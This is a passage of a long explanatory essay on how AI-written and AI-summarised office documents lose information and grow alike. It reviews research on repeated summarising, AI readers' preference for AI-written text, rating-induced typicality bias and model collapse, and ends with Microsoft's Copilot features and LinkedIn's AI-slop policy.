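Translating through French, German or Dutch did far less damage than translating through Thai. In the hardest version, where each round passed through four other languages, only about 5% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds. Mohamed and colleagues also had the models repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles in English, which is closer to office work, and accuracy was still falling at the hundredth round. A strict prompt that forbade additions and omissions helped, as did a low "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. With the temperature almost at zero, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady.

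The task matters as much as the number of rounds. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), six models each had to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue 20 human texts. Another copy of the same model then repeated the task on the output, and so on for 50 steps. Perez and colleagues ran each chain five times and tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became, but not whether they stayed accurate.

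They then estimated how strongly each chain pulled texts towards a fixed point, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two texts start ten points apart on some measure and finish two points apart, 20% of the difference remains and the pull is 0.8. The pull was weakest for rephrasing, stronger for taking inspiration and strongest for continuing. A request to "turn this into a strategy paper" gives the model about as much freedom as asking it to take inspiration from a text, so it probably distorts the text more than a request to tidy the wording. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are long out of date.

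Newer models lose less at each step, but their losses still add up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. Each task had an exact reverse. In one, a model split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back together. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference was damage. The researchers ran ten such round trips in a row, or 20 edits.

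| Model | Intact after 2 edits | Intact after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

Over 20 edits, the three best models lost an average of 1% to 1.7% of the document per edit. The errors were severe but infrequent, which makes them hard to spot. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code didn't help. Laban and colleagues chose demanding edits and included irrelevant files with each document, so a request to fix the spelling should do less harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since.

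Roslansky's chain had only two steps, and with a good model, the copying errors in two steps are too small to explain why he learned nothing. More likely, the sender put little into the prompt, or the summary left out what the sender had included. Even a good model has to drop about 95% of the words to cut 1,500 to 80.

### Summaries of summaries

Many AI assistants keep a running summary and rewrite it whenever something new arrives. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks one fact through this process in a model called gpt-6-luna. After eight sessions, the user's favourite skincare brand appeared 136 words into a 340-word summary. By session 30, the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the brand was almost at the end. The next few rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the system cut text from the end, and the brand was lost. At session 50, the only remaining line about skincare mentioned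 that the user's niece drinks a lot of water.

*ConCise* (2026) applies the data processing inequality to this practice. A single compression loses information once, but a model that keeps rewriting a summary can lose old facts each time. The paper proposes adding new conclusions to a list and leaving the old ones unchanged. For Tom and Priya, that would mean keeping Tom's four points word for word at the top of every later version.

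The most informative experiment on current models is Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), which separates the harm done by one summary from the harm done by repeated summarising. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. An AI agent that didn't know the rules failed, while one given a 300-character statement of them nearly always won. Liu then compared one agent that played a game eight times and remembered everything with eight agents that played once each and left a 300-character note for the next.

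All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight turns, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four, and between 19% and 48% of the benefit of experience had been lost in the notes. New agents did just as well when they received the complete record of earlier games, so changing the agent wasn't the problem. Liu then let each agent read that record before writing its note, but kept the note at 300 characters. For the two stronger of the three models Liu analysed this way, that recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the games where the loss was greatest, which showed that most of the damage had come from summarising summaries.

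Telling the agents to record their evidence, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little. Liu says this is because a note can only contain what its writer has worked out. Likewise, if Tom hasn't worked out how many people the desk needs, a better template won't put the answer in his document.

The practical lesson probably applies to office proposals too, although they differ from games with hidden rules and people in an office can usually ask the previous person a question. Priya's AI would write a better 80-word summary from the ticket records and Tom's own notes than from his generated document.

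### Whether AI readers prefer AI writing

When people suspect that AI wrote something, they tend to think less of the sender. AI models may instead favour AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between a human-written and an AI-written description of each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models were meant to pick the better item, so differences in the writing should have mattered little.

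On average, the models chose the AI-described item more often than human judges did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recalculated the results from the original counts and found that the five models, on average, chose the AI-described item about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films. The gap with people was clearest for products described by GPT-4, which each model chose 77% to 95% of the time and people chose 36% of the time.

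The result for papers is harder to interpret because the AI may have written better abstracts. In an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, though the judges were a small group of research assistants. Some models also strongly tended to pick whichever text came first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the texts didn't name their authors, so the models may not have been responding to AI authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that professionals had typically written the human product descriptions and abstracts, so the AI hadn't been competing against careless amateurs. Whether the model recognised an AI author or just favoured the style makes little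 difference to a person whose proposal loses.

Żatuchin also tested whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models, and found no detectable preference. The test would almost certainly have detected a preference of five percentage points. So the models seem to favour the same kind of writing, and a sender wouldn't need to know which AI the reader uses. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier.

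Epoch AI, a research group, tests current models on real tasks from its own work and marks them by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists graphic design and planning research projects among the tasks. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard. In research tasks they struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work. These weaknesses matter to anyone who relies on AI to summarise documents or choose between drafts.

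Hong's result doesn't contradict Żatuchin's, because the models and tasks were different, and a model may favour its own work for the same reasons it favours other AI text. Research on AI judges is also mixed. In a test of 20 models cited by Żatuchin, eight favoured their own answers over others of equal quality, and nine marked their own down.

A preference like this could matter a great deal where AI decides what people read. Suppose Priya receives ten proposals and has her AI pick three. If it favoured AI-written proposals as strongly as Laurito's models favoured AI-written product descriptions, it would choose an AI-written proposal over a plain human-written one for the same plan nearly four times in five. Once Tom's colleagues noticed which proposals got through, they would have good reason to let AI write theirs. But Roslansky described only AI summarising a single document, which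 doesn't involve choosing between documents.

### Whether it is a loop

Roslansky described a chain that ended with one disappointed reader. Such chains could get worse over time only if the end of one affected the start of the next, either through the text or through people's habits.

The text returns if Priya's summary goes into the minutes and Tom pastes the minutes into next quarter's prompt. By then "a two-person rota will provide sufficient cover" looks like something the company has established, although nobody has ever costed it. Let x be the number of original human points in the current version, r the share of them that survives each round, and u the number of new points that people add. Then:

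x in the next round = r × x + u

Suppose half the points survive each round. If Tom starts with four and nobody adds any, the later versions contain two, then one, then on average half a point. If somebody adds one new point each round, the number falls to three, then 2.5, and eventually settles at two. In general, if a share r of the points survives each round and people add u new ones, the number settles at u ÷ (1 − r), which is zero only if people add nothing. So AI can write and summarise every version without all the content disappearing, as long as people keep adding ideas of their own. If anyone trains models on the resulting text, it can also degrade what those models write, through a much longer loop known as model collapse.

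Habits could do more harm, because they lower the limit that the prompt sets. If Tom learns that Priya never reads his papers, he may type 20 words next time instead of 40. She then gets even less out of the result and stops opening his attachments. Both are behaving sensibly, but each gives the other a reason to do less. The decline continues only if each keeps noticing and responding to the other, and Tom may never find out that Priya had his paper summarised. None of these experiments follows a real sender and reader for the several months it would take to see whether this happens.

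"Doom loop" is therefore a fair warning, but it doesn't accurately describe what Roslansky reported. A disappointed reader can also easily stop the process, as Priya could by writing back to ask Tom what the rota would cost.

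## Why AI-written documents resemble one another

Tom's paper might look original to Priya until the head of sales sent her one with the same three phases and the same table of risks. Enough papers like these would create the "ocean of sameness" that Roslansky warned about.

### How a model comes to favour typical answers

A language model's initial training gives it a probability for each word that might come next. If most strategy papers open with customer expectations, that opening gets a high probability. A program that draws at random from those probabilities will still sometimes produce an unusual opening, as people do. But developers often exclude the least likely words to keep the text coherent. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which raising the temperature setting, which makes unlikely words more probable, increased incoherence more than novelty.

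Ratings narrow the output further. After the first stage, people score the model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well. If the raters like text that sounds familiar, the model learns to sound familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias, and they write a rating as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

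Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the rating. r_true is how good the answer really is, and ε is noise. The probability of that answer before any training on ratings, π_ref(y | x), stands in for how typical it is. The weight that raters give to typicality is α, which would be zero if they didn't care about it.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the researchers estimated α at 0.57 using one model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. But equally correct answers can differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to follow, so raters may have had a good reason to prefer the more typical ones.

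Training then looks for the highest ratings, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With β as the strength of that penalty, the probability of an answer after training is:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers the second factor is always the same, so only the power γ matters. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to such a power favours whatever was already the most likely. Suppose there are three equally good ways to clear the Saturday backlog, and several managers each ask the same model for one:

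| | Before ratings (γ = 1) | α equal to β (γ = 2) | α twice β (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend rota | 60% | 78% | 89% |
| Better self-service pages | 30% | 20% | 11% |
| Outside contractor | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Chance that two managers get the same suggestion | 46% | 65% | 80% |
| Average number of different suggestions among five managers | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

No single manager gets a worse suggestion, but Priya, who reads all five papers, sees fewer options. The effect depends on the possible answers being about equally good. If hiring the contractor were clearly the best choice, r_true could outweigh that answer's low starting probability. So typicality bias should matter more for a strategy paper, which can have many reasonable answers, than for a question about tax rates.

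Other research also points to the ratings stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites experiments in which training on example answers preserved variety and training on preferences then reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models trained on examples were more varied than the text they were meant to match, so predicting text does not always lead to sameness.

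AI-written documents also resemble one another because millions of people send similar short prompts to a handful of models. According to the LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity*, the model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. Wednesday is a good answer for any one user, who would have to compare answers with other users to notice the pattern.

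### Better stories that were more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known early experiment on whether AI makes people's writing more alike. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI, another could ask GPT-4 for a single three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

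Writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher than the unaided group for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was). Those who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most. Writers who could get only one idea gained less, 5.4% for novelty and 3.7% for usefulness.

Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. They then measured how closely the lists pointed in the same direction, which is called cosine similarity. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the others in its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases were about 11% and 9% of that range.

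The effect is modest, but people wrote these stories themselves with only a few sentences of inspiration from the AI, so the stories are closer to AI-assisted documents than to generated ones. When a sender lets the model write everything, it has many more chances to produce the typical option. The incentives also resemble those in the earlier cost model, since each writer gains by using AI while whoever reads all the documents bears the loss.

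### Whether different models also agree

Priya probably wouldn't see much more variety if her managers used different chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers exceeded 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

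Some of the requests were for ordinary marketing copy. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

These similarity scores are less dramatic than they look, because any two sensible answers to the same request will be somewhat alike. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their reference point, and those scored only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting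 meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but a high score doesn't by itself mean that two answers share an idea.

Neither team had a reliable set of human answers for comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so a group of people might well give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but excluded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

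### Evidence closer to the office

Studies of workplace writing are scarcer. *PersonaMail* (2026), a paper on AI email tools, warns that a model may write a polite, generic email without the casual tone, humour or cultural references its sender would have used. The paper relies partly on an experiment in which writing with a model made different people's argumentative essays more alike. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of workplace research, concludes that AI can improve each worker's output but make it less varied across workers. The review bases this on the Doshi and Hauser experiment, so it adds little independent evidence.

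Research papers are one kind of professional writing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that abstracts showed weaker traces of their authors' native languages after a language model rewrote them. This effect was larger than the difference between abstracts written before and after such models became common. The paper calls it an upper limit on the effect in practice, because many authors don't use AI and others use it only for occasional sentences. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that AI made the style more uniform but left the core content the same.

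For a company, similar ideas are a bigger problem than similar style. Uniform style can be useful, and many firms pay consultants to design templates that make every monthly report look the same. But if ten managers all recommend a weekend rota because a model listed it first, the company has only one idea to consider despite paying for ten papers.

The best contrary evidence comes from public websites. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that comments in a conservative Reddit forum had become more alike after late 2022. With one common type of embedding, the similarity score depends heavily on text length. When Liu and Shu compared the first 150 words of 20,000 comments instead of the first 10 words, the score rose by eight times as much as the change in the original study.

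Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any connection with the original topic or date. The replacements reproduced 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals. A similar test on 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, showed that longer answers fully accounted for an apparent jump in similarity on two large technical sites after ChatGPT's release. Once they allowed for length, Liu and Shu found no move towards sameness on the technical sites.

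They could not tell which of these posts AI had written, so people may have written most of them, and the result doesn't show that generated documents are varied. But a company measuring sameness in its own files could be misled if AI has made its reports longer, because they may score as more alike even if their ideas are as different as before. Doshi and Hauser's finding holds up better. When Liu and Shu remeasured the same stories with three other embeddings, the AI-assisted ones were still more alike on all three. One popular way of adjusting the scores reversed the result, but Liu and Shu trace the reversal to a flaw in the adjustment.

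### What a different prompt can change

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask for several answers and a probability for each. Tom would ask for five ways to clear the backlog, each with its probability, instead of one strategy paper. In creative writing tasks, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did no better than asking for many answers.

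Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. With the strongest wording, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance. Many more answers also fitted no clear idea, so some of the extra variety was probably just stranger wording.

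A prompt for unusual ideas also stops adding variety to a group's work if everyone copies it. Ten managers who all ask for five unusual options may get much the same five. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could request five ideas from AI produced more similar stories than those who worked unaided.

Supplying one's own material should work better, because it gives each model something different to start from. A manager might mention, for example, that Saturday's tickets take until Wednesday to clear, which no other manager's paper would include by chance. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites a study in which students who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to AI text, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt it wholesale. If offices are similar, the people who get the most help from AI may also contribute most to making documents alike.

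The source material has to come from people, though. An assistant such as Copilot can search a company's files, and more and more of those files may be AI-written. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's responses become less varied when the documents it retrieves are its own, which can happen without anyone retraining the model.

### Model collapse in a hundred reports

Model collapse is the problem that Jez Corden of Windows Central read into Roslansky's post. He wrote that AI data sets since 2023 are "doomed" to rely on AI output. (Researchers call the narrowing described above *mode* collapse, which doesn't help.)

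Model collapse takes several generations of models. Suppose a company has 100 reports written by people, and one of them recommends closing the support desk. A model learns the share of each recommendation perfectly, then writes 100 new reports at random from those shares. The chance that none of them recommends closure is:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If the company trains the next model only on the new reports and none recommends closure, that model gives closure a probability of zero, and the idea can't return in any later generation. If some of the reports do recommend closure, it can still disappear in the next generation. Overall, the chance that it has disappeared is about 53% by the second generation and more than 80% by the tenth. Common recommendations can also disappear eventually, but rare ones usually go first.

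Real models add their own mistakes to this bad luck. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use "early collapse" to mean losing the rare parts of the original data, and "late collapse" to mean ending up with something that hardly resembles it. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process.

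Later generations of the model became worse at predicting the real articles. They produced more and more text that the first model would have been likely to produce, along with some that it would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round of training, performance fell only slightly.

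### What happens if the human text stays

The jackrabbit experiment threw away all the human articles after the first round, which an AI company has no reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding each new batch to it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. When they replaced the data, errors grew with each generation. When they kept everything, errors stayed level or fell. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this was a test of keeping the first dataset rather than of keeping human writing.)

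For a simple statistical model, they also proved how far the error can grow. If c is the error in the first generation and n is the number of generations, then:

error when replacing data = c × n

error when keeping data = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c × π²/6

When each new batch of data replaces the last, the error grows to 10 times its first value after ten generations and 100 times after a hundred. When new batches are added to the existing data, it grows to only 1.55 times after ten generations and 1.63 times after a hundred, because each batch is a smaller share of the total. The tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to a hundredth. In the example of the 100 reports, keeping the originals ensures that the one recommending closure stays in the training data.

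Later work supports this reply but makes it less reassuring. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) confirms that accumulating data prevents collapse. In one experiment, a small model trained only on AI text for six generations kept 4% of its original coverage of rare words. With 30% fresh data in each round, the decline stopped, but only after coverage had fallen to 41%. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human text than earlier work implied, and that a small fixed share may not be enough. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026), which tested GPT-2, an old model, found that the share of AI text in the training data mattered far more than how many different models had written it.

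Keeping old text also doesn't supply new text. *No Model Required* (2026) points out that adding human data in every round assumes people will keep writing it, which is slow and expensive. A model needs recent writing to learn about next year's employment law, for example, even if it can learn about medieval churches from an archive.

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight in 28 papers, ranging from any loss of performance to a complete breakdown. They consider the worst predictions unrealistic, because AI companies keep their old data and improve its quality, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. Corden's "doomed" is too strong, because AI companies still have the text they collected before 2023 and their models have kept improving since.

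### Two different loops

In Roslansky's loop, the company's thinking suffers as people pass documents to one another. Tom and Priya could exchange generated papers every week for a year without changing how either of their chatbots works. Model collapse, by contrast, makes the next model worse, even for someone who writes a careful prompt, and only the people who choose the training data can prevent it.

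The sameness that Roslansky complained about can arise without model collapse. A model trained entirely on human writing can give most managers the same weekend rota, because one round of training on human ratings is enough to make it favour that rota.

Documents from the first loop can feed the second only by becoming training data. A paper that stays in Priya's inbox, and that no AI company trains on, can't contribute to model collapse. But Tom's paper might go on the company's website, or parts of it might become a LinkedIn post, and an AI company might then collect it for its next model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes an internet already filling with AI-written text. One more strategy paper would make no difference, but millions could if they crowded out human writing or if developers stopped keeping enough of it.

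## Whether Microsoft shares responsibility

Jez Corden of Windows Central accepted that Roslansky was describing a real irritation at work, and wrote that the phrase "no shit" came to mind. But he objected to hearing about it from an executive at Microsoft, which he called "the undisputed monarch of AI slop". "Microsoft unleashed this mess," he wrote. "Perhaps take some responsibility?"

Neither Roslansky nor Microsoft appears to have answered him in public, so any defence has to draw on Microsoft's documentation, its earlier statements and the facts of the story.

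### What the critics object to

Much of Corden's article is about other problems, such as data centres, the price of computer parts, clutter in Windows, and training data that he considers stolen. Even if Microsoft fixed all of these, people would still send each other generated reports.

黑白 made a more relevant argument, citing Copilot's spread and Microsoft's efforts to get businesses to adopt AI agents. 黑白 also gave the company some credit. In November 2025, many users objected when Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, confirmed plans to rebuild the system around agents. Microsoft then promised improvements and is now working on a button for uninstalling AI from Windows.

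Roslansky's inconsistency doesn't make his criticism false, since a document with nothing new in it wastes the reader's time whoever points this out. Corden already agrees with that, so it doesn't work as a defence against him. He wants executives who complain about AI slop to do something about it. He praises another Microsoft executive who talks about slop, the Xbox chief Asha Sharma, because she has also given players features they wanted.

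The critics claim that Microsoft builds the tools that write and summarise documents like Roslansky's, promoted AI writing on LinkedIn, and pressed its own staff to use AI. Corden concentrates on the tools and mentions LinkedIn in passing. The complaint about staff comes mainly from the open letter that Kerr reported in November, more than two months after Roslansky's post. One way to judge each claim is to ask what Microsoft could have done instead, and whether that would have spared anyone a useless document.

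### Drafting and summarising in Word and Outlook

Copilot in Word helps people go "from a blank page to a polished document faster", according to Microsoft's *Draft and add content with Copilot in Word*. The writer opens the Copilot panel, describes the document and selects "Generate". Copilot can use the writer's files, emails and meetings, and sometimes the web. The writer can then keep the draft, discard it, ask for another or request changes. Some subscribers can also choose the model, including Claude models from Anthropic, which competes with Microsoft in AI.

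When a colleague opens the document, Word may display a summary above the first line. Microsoft's *Create a summary of your document with Copilot in Word* says the summary appears already open only if the reader has a paid work licence for Copilot and the document is saved in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's online storage services. The document also needs at least 200 words, which take 50 seconds to read at the speed assumed for Tom's paper, so Word will summarise documents so short that hardly anyone needs a summary. Microsoft warns that the summary doesn't always include citations to the later parts of a document, which makes claims from those parts harder to check.

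Outlook offers the same two services for email. In one training course, Microsoft tells users that they can turn short notes into full emails and use Copilot to reduce a thread to concise bullet points. In another, it promises to help people "write emails quickly and turn long email threads into short summaries". If the sender starts with three bullet points and the reader wants three bullet points, the sender could just send the bullet points.

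The features differ in who has to start them:

| Program | Feature | How it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Draft a document | The writer describes it and selects "Generate" |
| Word | Summarise a document | Automatically when the reader opens it, if the licence, storage and settings allow |
| Outlook | Draft an email | The writer selects the Copilot icon or "Draft with Copilot" |
| Outlook | Summarise a thread | The reader selects "Summary by Copilot" or "Summarize" |

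Copilot writes only when somebody asks it to, although the option can be hard to miss. Microsoft's *Draft an email message with Copilot in Outlook* mentions "Draft with Copilot" text in the space where the user would type the message. In spring 2026 Microsoft also planned to let Outlook users work on a draft with Copilot in a chat beside the email, according to itelio's *(Updated) Collaborate with Copilot in Outlook while drafting email* (2026).

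Word's summary is the only one of the four that can appear without being requested. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot’s Automatic Summary for Word Documents* (2024) reported that readers could collapse it, but the only way to disable it seemed to be to remove the person's Copilot licence. Microsoft later described a setting that let readers choose how summaries appeared in all their documents. In July 2025 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum about summaries they had never switched on, and the reply said this was probably because Copilot was enabled by default in Word.

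Microsoft says people who sign in with a personal account can clear a box marked "Enable Copilot", but this works only for one app on one device. Someone who uses Word, Excel and PowerPoint on two computers would have to clear it six times. At work, the employer's settings also matter, so an employee who dislikes the summaries may have to raise it with the IT department.

The launch announcement could help the critics' case more than any of these settings. In *Automatically summarize Word documents with Copilot*, published in August 2024, Visser (2024), a product manager on the Word team, explained why Word needed the feature: "We live in a world of content abundance". Visser wrote that a reader could understand the key points "without having to read through the entire document". Two years later Roslansky warned of "a very expensive way to avoid writing and reading". Microsoft had been selling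 Word's summaries as a way to avoid some reading and as a remedy for too much content, while Word would also generate more of it.

Visser's argument is reasonable when a reader needs only the outline of a long report, and people wrote far too many such reports before AI. It is weaker when another copy of Copilot has just expanded the document from one line.

### What Nadella asked for

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already written about how people should deal with one another when they all have AI. His *Looking Ahead to 2026*, on his blog sn scratchpad, opens by saying that people are beginning to tell "spectacle" from "substance" in AI. In the sentence that caused the trouble, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Get Beyond The Arguments Of Slop vs Sophistication*, Nadella says that people need to get past the argument over slop versus sophistication and find "a new equilibrium"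 that allows for everyone having "cognitive amplifier tools as we relate to each other".

Nadella was asking how people should understand each other once they all use AI. Readers who can't tell how much thought went into a colleague's proposal have this problem. But few people took it that way. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella really wants you to stop calling AI slop* treated it as a complaint about the word "slop", though he hadn't asked anyone to stop using it. GamesRadar's *Microsoft CEO resorts to blogging in defense of AI* joked that this was what its writer would say "if I was tired of losing the arguments of slop". The suspicion is understandable, since Nadella's company sells AI and he was asking people to move on from a complaint about its quality.

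Nadella's post supports both sides. He wrote that what matters is "how people choose to apply" a model, which puts the responsibility on the sender. But he also described how people relate to each other as "the product design question we need to debate and answer", The Decoder reported. If it is a product design question, Microsoft has to answer at least part of it.

### What Microsoft could have designed differently

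If Microsoft had never put a drafting tool in Word, the person who sent Roslansky the document could still have pasted in text from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and that may be what happened. In the trial that Dillon and colleagues analysed, Copilot did not significantly change the number of documents people completed. Leaving the tool out would therefore probably have prevented few useless documents, and people who write badly or in a second language would have lost something useful.

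But every AI company can make this argument, and if they all rely on it, none of them will change anything. Unlike most of its rivals, Microsoft also makes the programs in which many office workers both write and read documents, so it can change what happens between the writing and the reading.

Microsoft could start by changing how Word asks for a prompt. It suggests that writers tell Copilot key details "like topic, audience, tone, format, and length". Someone could supply all five by asking for a confident five-page paper with headings on weekend support, for the head of operations, without giving any opinions or facts. Word could also ask what the writer thinks and what they haven't checked yet. People who typed only a topic would then see that more was needed. Some would leave the answer blank, but they would at least have noticed that they had nothing to add.

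Tom's prompt, by contrast, did contain his views, but the document dropped his warning that he hadn't costed the idea. Word already has most of a solution to this problem. Visser suggested that authors open the summary of their own document to see how it "will come across to your audience". Tom would have read that a two-person rota "will provide enough cover", and he might have remembered that this was a guess. But Word keeps the summary collapsed for the author, the only person who could still correct the document before anyone else wastes time on it. Microsoft could make Word open it automatically when the author clicks "Share".

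Word could also show readers which passages Copilot wrote and whether the sender changed them. Microsoft's researchers have proposed a short handoff summary with similar information. This information would save readers some guessing, but senders who expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI could generate the text elsewhere and paste it in. Word would then show it as the sender's own typing, which might be worse than showing nothing.

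Switching off the automatic summary would have made no difference to Roslansky, who chose to have the document summarised. It might help other readers, who may see Copilot's summary before they read the original. When the original is a careful two-page proposal, the summary gives them a reason not to read it.

No one seems to have tested any of these changes on real office documents. Microsoft could do so fairly easily, since it has run a trial across dozens of companies before. For instance, it could open the summary for half of all authors when they share a document and count how many go back to edit the document.

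Microsoft attaches a warning telling writers to verify facts, numbers and citations, and saying that they are "responsible for deciding whether to keep, revise, or remove Copilot-generated content" before they share it. It is fair to say that writers should check their work, but this leaves all the checking to them, much as the "please verify" labels that annoyed some Microsoft employees leave it to the reader.

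### How LinkedIn reversed its policy

Microsoft actively promoted AI writing on LinkedIn. Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool* says that the site once promoted a "rewrite with AI" button on every post. Other reports call the tool "enhance your post". LinkedIn usually defended AI as a way to help people get started. Its representative Adam Walkiewicz told WIRED that AI could help someone review a draft or "beat the blank page problem", but that members' original thoughts and ideas were what mattered (quoted in InsideHook's *Does LinkedIn Have a Generative AI Problem?*).

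By the spring of 2026, LinkedIn members were creating 14% more content than a year earlier, and AI allowed many of them to produce a lot of very poor material, according to comments by LinkedIn's executive editor, Laura Lorenzetti, reported in Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*. In May the company announced that it would discourage such posts.

LinkedIn's editors and content managers used detailed definitions to label thousands of posts as generic or original, and usually more than one person checked each post. The company then trained classifiers on these examples to sort the rest. Posts classified as generic stay on the site, but LinkedIn shows them to fewer people, often only the author's direct contacts.

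For comments, the classifiers also measure how fast and how often an account posts, because automated accounts comment far more than people do. LinkedIn had already banned automated commenting tools, to little effect. It also targeted what it calls attention-bait videos, such as long footage of construction accidents with a few platitudes about workplace safety.

This policy is close to what Roslansky wrote in August. LinkedIn said it didn't want to punish members for using AI, only for posting material without original insight or expertise. By that standard, a post full of empty advice should not pass even if a person typed every word.

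On 30 July LinkedIn went further, adding a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post and announcing that it was removing its "enhance" tool. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a proofreading feature would replace the tool and correct posts without changing the writer's voice. Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, said that slop was hard to define and that members' reports would help the company tune its models. LinkedIn was also blocking hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day.

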